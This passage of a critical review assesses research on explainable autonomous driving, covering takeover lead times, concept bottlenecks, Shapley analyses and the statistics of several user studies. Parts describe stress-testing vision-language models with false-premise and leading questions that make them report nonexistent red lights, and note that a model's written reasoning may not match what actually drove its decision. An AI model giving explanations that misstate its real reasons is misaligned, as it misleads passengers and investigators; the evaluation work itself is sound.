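There is better evidence on lead time, which is how much warning a driver gets before having to take control. Huang and Pitts compared 4 seconds with 7 and found that drivers given 4 took over faster but did it worse. Mok and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 2, 5 and 8 seconds. Wan and Xu found that 3 seconds impaired drivers' performance, and that drivers did better with more than 10.

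At 50 km/h a car travels 56 metres in 4 seconds, 97 metres in 7 and 139 metres in 10. To give a 10-second warning at that speed, the car must identify the problem about 139 metres away, which it can't do if the problem is a stopped van around a blind corner. It could still warn the driver about the corner itself.

The survey concludes from these studies that an urgent handover should happen "within a few seconds", which is odd because the studies are evidence that a few seconds is too short. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop from 50 km/h in about 14 metres. These distances suggest that a car that finds a problem 56 metres ahead should usually brake rather than ask for help. Takeover requests make more sense for problems the car can foresee, such as the end of the area where it can drive.

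### The speed sign, live and afterwards

In the safety paper's example of the altered speed sign, an explanation could help during the drive as well as in a log afterwards. As the car approaches the sign, the dashboard could display, "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating." A passenger who knows that 85 is far too high for that road could press the stop button.

The example is persuasive, although a live explanation would need very few words to help the driver. The Tesla's display already showed the figure 85 during the test, which would have given a driver who noticed it most of the explanation. A rule of explaining only critical situations could also have suppressed the message, because the software registered an ordinary change of speed limit.

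Goebel and Atakishiyev tend to pair "live" with "intrinsic" and "post-hoc" with "after the trip", but the timing of an explanation is separate from how it is produced. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model built to be understandable, while a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the decision. Either kind can be shown on a dashboard within a second or kept in a log for years.

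As with the log of reasons, an explanation's source matters more than its timing. A separate language model that correctly read the sign as 35 might attribute the acceleration to a clear road, which would hide the fault. An explanation taken from the value the controller used would show the misread limit of 85.

### The research agenda

This is a good reason to build more driving models with intrinsic explanations, the first item on the survey's agenda. Most existing explanations are post-hoc. The survey follows Cynthia Rudin in recommending a prototype layer, an extra stage in an image classifier. During training, the network selects representative parts of objects, such as a wheel or a wing. Given a new image, it measures how closely parts of that image resemble the stored ones and adds up the evidence, so the explanation is part of the calculation.

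Rudin's examples suggest that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. A driving study by Xu and colleagues offers some support, since a model trained to predict four driving actions chose them more accurately when it also learned to predict 21 kinds of reason. However, *Explainability of Large Language Models* describes a study in which an interpretable model helped people work more efficiently but was worse at classifying insurance liability. The trade-off seems to depend on the task, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a whole car.

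The next proposal is model-based RL. A model-free system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, while a model-based system also learns how its surroundings respond, so it can predict the results of an action before taking it. In an architecture called Dyna, the system starts from an imagined state and produces an action, a predicted next state and a predicted reward. At an amber light, engineers might see that the system predicts it will stop at the line if it brakes but be in the middle of the junction on red if it continues, which is a reason to brake.

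The survey describes planning of this kind as inherently explainable, which goes too far. A predicted state explains very little if it is a list of a thousand unlabeled numbers. But if engineers can turn it into a picture or a map, even a wrong prediction is useful because they can see what the system got wrong.

General value functions extend the same idea to particular questions. In ordinary RL, a value function predicts the total future reward from a state s. A general value function predicts the total of any chosen signal c:

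v(s) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

Here E means the expected value while the car follows a given driving policy, and γ sets the weight given to later signals. If c is 1 for every second until arrival and 0 afterwards, and γ is 1, then v(s) is the expected number of seconds left in the trip. With a different signal, v(s) could be the chance of meeting a red light at the next junction. These forecasts have the advantage that anyone can check them against what happens, but a forecast explains an action only if the controller used it to choose that action.

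The survey also proposes organizing the software around a hierarchy of questions that drivers ask themselves, such as whether the pedestrians ahead intend to cross. It links this hierarchy to "options", which are longer actions with their own policy and end point. A lane change, for instance, ends when the car is in the new lane. Options are closer to how people describe driving than a stream of tiny steering commands is. The authors don't specify which questions sit above which, or how an answer would change the car's action.

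All this leads to "AV 2.0", an industry term for end-to-end cars built on large pretrained models. The survey's version joins vision, language and action in one system, which can drive, describe what it is doing and keep learning from its surroundings. The authors want it to deal with the five safety problems and have a fail-safe. Continual learning creates a difficulty for their own framework, though, because a car that keeps learning after the regulator has tested it is no longer the car that passed. The regulator would have to test each update, or the company would have to stop the learning between tests.

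### What had caught on by 2026

The proposal to join vision, language and action has been taken up the most. Wayve followed LINGO-1 in 2024 with LINGO-2, which both drives and comments on its driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, writes out its reasoning along with its planned path, and Nvidia trained it partly by rewarding agreement between the two. This improves on a separate commentator because the same model produces the words and the driving.

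Other items have had a more mixed reception. Companies now build learned world models, such as Wayve's GAIA-1, but use them mainly to generate scenes for training and testing, and much less to explain actions. General value functions and question hierarchies have largely stayed in research. Goebel and Atakishiyev have pursued intrinsic explanation themselves in their 2026 preprint with Azad, where they build attention into the driving model.

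Their paper *Explainability of Large Language Models* casts more doubt on the success of written reasoning than the 2024 survey, which treated invented explanations as a serious flaw in a very promising technology. The paper argues that asking a language model to explain itself cannot guarantee a faithful answer. The model produces an explanation as it does any other text, by predicting likely words, and nothing forces those words to match the process that led to its decision.

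Chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, has the same weakness because it may not describe how the model reached that answer. In the paper's example, a model solving a problem about apples (10 − 3 + 5 = 12) may write each step correctly but have reached 12 by recognizing a familiar pattern. Similarly, a car's model could write "pedestrian ahead, so braking" when it actually braked because of the brake lights of the car in front. Rewarding agreement between words and action, as Nvidia did, makes the explanation more likely to match the braking but doesn't show that the pedestrian caused it.

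The paper offers two remedies of very different quality. One is a set of four conditions for a trustworthy explanation. The model should answer "why" questions correctly, answer questions about alternatives and changed circumstances, distinguish facts from beliefs, and decline to answer when it doesn't know. The group tried such questions on four recorded driving scenes, and the model, Video-LLaMA2, did well on three. But Video-LLaMA2 was not driving the car, so it could have answered every question perfectly without revealing why the driver braked. These are good tests of whether a model understands a scene, but the paper is wrong to treat them as tests of faithfulness.

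The better remedy is a concept bottleneck. The model first predicts human-defined concepts, such as "pedestrian crossing" or "red light", and then chooses its action from those concepts alone. Engineers can switch off "pedestrian crossing" and see whether the action changes from "Stop" to "Go", without editing the image. The model may still rely on the wrong cues to detect a pedestrian, and the list of concepts may leave out something important, such as a horse. But engineers can test the link from concept to action, and according to the paper, researchers have already tried the method in driving.

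## What the experiments tested and found

Goebel and Atakishiyev's own experiments have mostly tested the kind of explanation they rank lower in their research agenda, in which a separate model explains driving it does not control. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2023) began with still images in *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a written question about a picture. The team used reinforcement learning to train a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and filmed its trips. They then selected frames of five actions: going straight, following a bend to the left or right, and turning left or right at a T-junction.

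Every action had one fixed question and answer. For a left-hand bend, the question was "Why is the car turning to the left?" and the answer was "Because the road is bending to the left." The authors fine-tuned an existing VQA model on 250 frames, 50 for each action. They tested it on 100 others, 20 for each action, from the same simulated town and a similar one. The model chose from about 1,000 possible answers, nearly all of them left over from its earlier training on ordinary photographs.

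The model got 80 of the 100 frames right. It was right on all 20 frames for each of four actions and wrong on all 20 left-hand bends, which it mostly mistook for right-hand ones. Because the results were uniform within each action, the test is closer to five trials than to 100. The authors suspect that ambiguous frames and the shapes of the curves in the training data caused the errors, and they want to train on more than 50,000 frames.

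More frames would not fix the design, because the question already includes the action and each action has only one right answer. A five-row table matching actions to answers would score 100% without the pictures. The VQA model had the pictures as well and did worse, so its score is very weak evidence of whether it understood the road.

### Could the answers be the car's reasons?

The simulated car followed a route of 15 waypoints from a planning program. It knew where the waypoints lay, its speed v, its sideways distance d from the proper line and its yaw φ, the angle between its heading and the lane. While it stayed in its lane, each step of its reward was

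|v cos φ| − |v sin φ| − |v||d|

so it gained by moving quickly along the lane and lost by pointing or drifting away from it. Leaving the road or hitting something cost 200 points, and reaching the destination earned 100.

The fixed answer for a left turn at a T-junction is that there is no obstacle on the right and the car can turn safely. By the authors' description, that cannot have been the car's reason, because none of its inputs describes an obstacle. It turned left because the route went left. "Because the road is clear" cannot have been a reason either. The answer about a bend is closer to the car's actual reason, since the waypoints bend with the road. The penalty for collisions may have shaped how the car learned to drive, but it did not give the car a way to detect obstacles. The authors once call the video frames the car's "states", which might suggest a camera input, but their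 account of the training includes none.

Researchers could easily check this in a simulator by parking a truck to the right of the junction and running the same route again. If the car still turned left, the absence of an obstacle was not its reason. Atakishiyev and colleagues report no such test, but they acknowledge that they built the explanations independently of the car's decisions and that such explanations may not reflect how it decides. This is a serious problem for their proposal to store the answers for accident investigators.

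### Questions with a false premise

For the interface paper, Atakishiyev and colleagues replaced their small VQA model with LLaVA, a general model that handles both images and text. They chose five street scenes from a Berkeley dataset and asked two questions about each, an ordinary one and an adversarial one with a false premise. In one scene, the car goes straight on at a green light, where a sign forbids right turns. When asked about a right turn, LLaVA should have replied that the car was going straight, but it didn't correct the question. It also failed on the other four adversarial questions. The team attributed this to the language prior problem, in which the wording of a question influences the answer more than the picture does.

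The Berkeley dataset consists of recordings of people driving, although the paper refers to an autonomous car. A good answer shows only that the model understood the scene, as in the group's trial of Video-LLaMA2.

Twenty people, aged 20 to 47, then judged LLaVA's answers in an online questionnaire. They accepted the answers to ordinary questions in 78 of 100 judgments, though in two of the scenes only 12 of the 20 did. They rejected the answers to adversarial questions in 97 of 100 judgments and were unsure in the other three. However, the questionnaire described what the car was doing. A passenger who cannot see the road lacks that information and is also more likely to ask a mistaken question by accident.

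The participants also said whether incorrect answers would affect their feeling of safety. Seventeen said yes. The authors tested this against the null hypothesis that 60% of people would be affected, using

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share in the sample, p₀ is the 60% benchmark and n is 20. This gives z = 2.28, above the 1.645 needed for significance at the 5% level. For comfort, the figure was 14 of 20, which gives z = 0.91 and is not significant.

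The arithmetic is right, but the benchmark is arbitrary. The authors took 60% from the first part of the study, where it was the lowest acceptance rate for any ordinary answer, and accepting an answer has nothing to do with feeling safe. Against a benchmark of 70%, z would be 1.46 and the safety result would not be significant either. The participants were also sitting at a computer and predicting how they would feel, just after reading five bad answers. Everyone saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations build trust, and the authors' wider argument depends on that claim.

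Later evidence is mixed on whether newer models do better. Video-LLaMA2 mostly did well in the group's own trial. But Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues found with their 2025 benchmark, DriveBench, that vision-language models often gave plausible answers about driving from general knowledge or cues in the text, especially when the images were degraded or missing. A model that can answer without the image is less likely to notice when a question contradicts it.

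### Six clips and four combinations

The safety paper uses video instead of still images. Atakishiyev and colleagues chose six clips of 4 to 12 seconds and asked another general model, Video-LLaVA, questions about them. They sorted the results by whether the car acted correctly and whether the explanation was correct.

| Action | Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Video-LLaVA answered ordinary questions about three clips correctly |
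| Right | Wrong | The car turned right. Asked why it was turning left, Video-LLaVA replied that it was avoiding oncoming traffic |
| Wrong | Right | No clip. The authors imagine a car that runs a red light and an explanation that admits the mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | The car drove through a red light, and Video-LLaVA reported that the light had turned green |

In the remaining clip there was no traffic light at all, but a leading question got Video-LLaVA to report a red one.

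One clip is enough to prove that a failure can happen, so these failures are worth knowing about. But three failures in six clips do not give a failure rate of 50%, because the authors chose both the clips and the questions deliberately. Six clips would be far too few even if they had been chosen at random. A model that got half of all ordinary questions wrong would still answer three in a row correctly one time in eight. The three successes also came from real footage and the three failures from a simulator, so the unfamiliar look of the simulated streets may have contributed to the failures.

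A deeper problem with the four combinations is that the authors count an explanation as correct if it fits the scene, which puts one of their best examples in the wrong place. The message about the altered speed sign is useful, but it repeats the Tesla's misreading and so is false about the road. Because the car's action was also wrong, the example falls in the last row of the table, which the authors call the most undesirable.

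Video-LLaVA's report that the red light was green could have been just as useful if the driving software had made the same mistake. But Video-LLaVA had no access to the inner workings of that software, which Atakishiyev calls "generally a black box" in a remark quoted in *Explainable AI*.

### Which measurements matter when following a car

One experiment in the safety paper does examine a driving model's own decisions, but it was done by Cui and colleagues, not Goebel and Atakishiyev. They used reinforcement learning to train a car to follow another vehicle. Its inputs were the distance to the car in front and both cars' forward and sideways speeds. It could slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

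Cui and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. In an invented example, a model's tendency to brake is 0.2 with no information, 0.6 given only the distance, 0.4 given only the speed, and 0.9 given both. Distance adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Speed adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its value is 0.25.

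In Cui's results, distance and the two forward speeds mattered most, and the sideways speeds hardly mattered. Atakishiyev and colleagues conclude that engineers can remove the sideways speeds from the model. This doesn't follow, because two cars in the same lane have a sideways speed of almost zero nearly all the time, and an input that barely changes cannot affect the output much. The charts also show averages, which can hide an input that matters only rarely. An input that shifts the output by 0.5 in one moment out of 1,000, and by nothing in the rest, has an average value of 0.0005.

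The rare moment might be when another car cuts in. A car moving sideways at 1 metre per second takes about 3.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. At 100 km/h, the car behind travels 97 metres in that time. The model has no input for sideways position, so without the sideways speeds it has no information that the other car is moving across.

Shapley values show which inputs a model uses but don't show whether it should use them. An engineer could equally read Cui's charts as a warning that the car had never learned to deal with merging traffic. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to retrain the model without the sideways speeds and test it in traffic where cars cut in. The safety paper describes no such test.

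### A model that decides first and explains second

The group's most recent driving model builds the explanation into the network. The model, presented in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026), extracts features at several scales from a dashboard camera image. An attention module then gives more weight to the features and parts of the image that seem important. One part of the network, the action head, scores four actions: moving forward, stopping or slowing, turning left and turning right. Another part, the reason head, uses those scores and the image features to select from 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green".

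The paper argues that a network must make its decision before it can explain it. That order is sensible for producing a relevant explanation, but it means that information flows only from the decision to the reason. Engineers could change the reason head's output to anything, and the car would do the same thing. In the concept bottleneck described earlier, information flows the other way, from the named concepts to the action.

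The main dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,835 images that people have labeled with actions and reasons, including 4,548 for testing. The paper measures success by the F1 score. Precision is the share of the model's chosen labels that are right, recall is the share of the right labels that it chose, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.551 for reasons, the highest of the nine models compared, and 0.710 for actions, where four others scored higher. On nu-AR, a second dataset of 1,502 images, it scored 0.584 for reasons, again higher than the two other models tested, but came second for actions.

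These scores average over all the images. When each kind of reason counts equally, the score for reasons on BDD-OIA falls to 0.384, because the model does badly on rare ones. A passenger would hear good explanations of ordinary traffic lights but poor ones of some of the situations most likely to hurt someone. The model scored 0.509 for pedestrians, only 0.114 for riders such as cyclists, who appear as a reason in just 233 images, and zero for a car turning left or right in front.

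Hosseini Azad and colleagues also introduce a Joint F1 score, which counts a prediction as correct only when the action and the reason are both right. Their model scored 0.487, against 0.462 for the only competing model whose code they could run. They interpret this as making the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases, but F1 gives partial credit for an image when only some of its action-reason pairs are right. If every image had two correct pairs, and the model always found one and got the other wrong, it would score 50% without getting any image fully right.

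Another problem is that the list of 33 acceptable pairs includes stopping paired with "solid line on the left", which is a reason not to change lanes but not a reason to stop. The dataset lists actions and reasons separately, so the authors had to decide which pairs were acceptable. They recommend that future datasets label the pairs directly.

Even with perfect labels, comparing the model's reasons against them would measure only whether those reasons match people's. They could match every time even if something else caused the model to brake. The paper also presents heat maps, which highlight the same objects that the text mentions. But each map gives half its weight to the action and half to the reasons, so an object that affected only the text would also be highlighted, and some of the agreement comes from how the maps were made. A map of the action alone would be a fairer test, and covering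 the highlighted object to see whether the action changed would be better still.

The paper compares the new model with CBM-AUC, a concept bottleneck model that scored nearly as high, with 0.522 for reasons and 0.704 for actions. CBM-AUC did about five points worse on actions when each action counted equally. It also uses some unnamed concepts, so it isn't fully transparent, but these are small drawbacks given that its reasons can affect what the car does.

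### Explanations that draw on the planner

The best recent evidence on faithful explanations comes from another group. Kenny (2024) and eight co-authors introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which causally ties a learned planner's decisions to concepts that people understand, without making the planner drive worse. It produces short messages such as "close to cyclist". *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that these messages helped safety drivers predict a real car's behavior more accurately on a private track. A larger simulator study with non-experts had similar results.

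Asking people to predict the car's behavior is a much better test of an explanation than asking them whether it sounds right. When a planner makes a strange decision, an accurate description of the street may not help anyone foresee it, but a message that reflects the planner's reasoning should. Motional, which developed CW-Net with MIT, also tested it on public roads around Las Vegas. The company used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps that the messages could help explain, so the benefit may be smaller with a better planner. A driver who predicts a mistake also still has to react in time to prevent it.

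### Five uses and the evidence for them

The safety paper names five uses for explanations: to control, enhance, defend, adapt and comply.

Control means that people in the car can step in when something goes wrong. Hampson (2025) also highlights this use in *Beyond the Black Box*, an IEEE Spectrum article about the paper, and gives the misread speed sign as the example. Nobody in Goebel and Atakishiyev's experiments had a car to stop, so the best support for this use comes from CW-Net. Enhancing means finding and fixing faults after the event. The low scores for riders in the 2026 paper are useful for this because they show engineers where the model needs more data. Cui's charts could also be useful if engineers treat them as a reason to run more tests.

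The case for explanations as a defense is weaker. Goebel and Atakishiyev say that explanations can expose security flaws, and they cite their trick questions as evidence. But those questions exposed flaws in Video-LLaVA, which the car did not need in order to drive, and adding a model that people can fool gives attackers another target.

Adapting means learning from rare situations, where the group's explanations have so far been worst. Explanations are also meant to let regulators check whether a car complies with the rules. No regulator took part in any of these studies, and an explanation that misidentifies a red light as green would mislead a regulator.

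### Better answers and honest doubt

Atakishiyev and colleagues propose three remedies for adversarial questions. Developers could include such questions in the training data, with answers that correct the premise. They could also build models that reason with human-defined concepts, or have the system give no explanation when it cannot give a sound one.

Training on questions with false premises would probably help, but developers would have to include questions with true premises, or the model might learn to reject those too. Staying silent is safer than inventing a traffic light, but the model has to detect that it is inventing one. A simpler remedy for questions about the car's own movements is to have the software compare the question with the steering command before the language model answers. That check would have caught the false left turn, but not the imaginary red light.

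The authors also want explanations to include a confidence level, especially in fog or at night. This is a good idea, but a 70% figure could be the probability that the shape ahead is a pedestrian or that the pedestrian is why the car braked. A passenger in fog mostly needs the first figure, and an accident investigator needs both. Either figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that statements made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time.

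For one nu-AR image, the 2026 model left out a correct reason because it scored 48.5%, just below the 50% cut-off. A passenger reading the list without the scores would not have known how close that reason came to being included.
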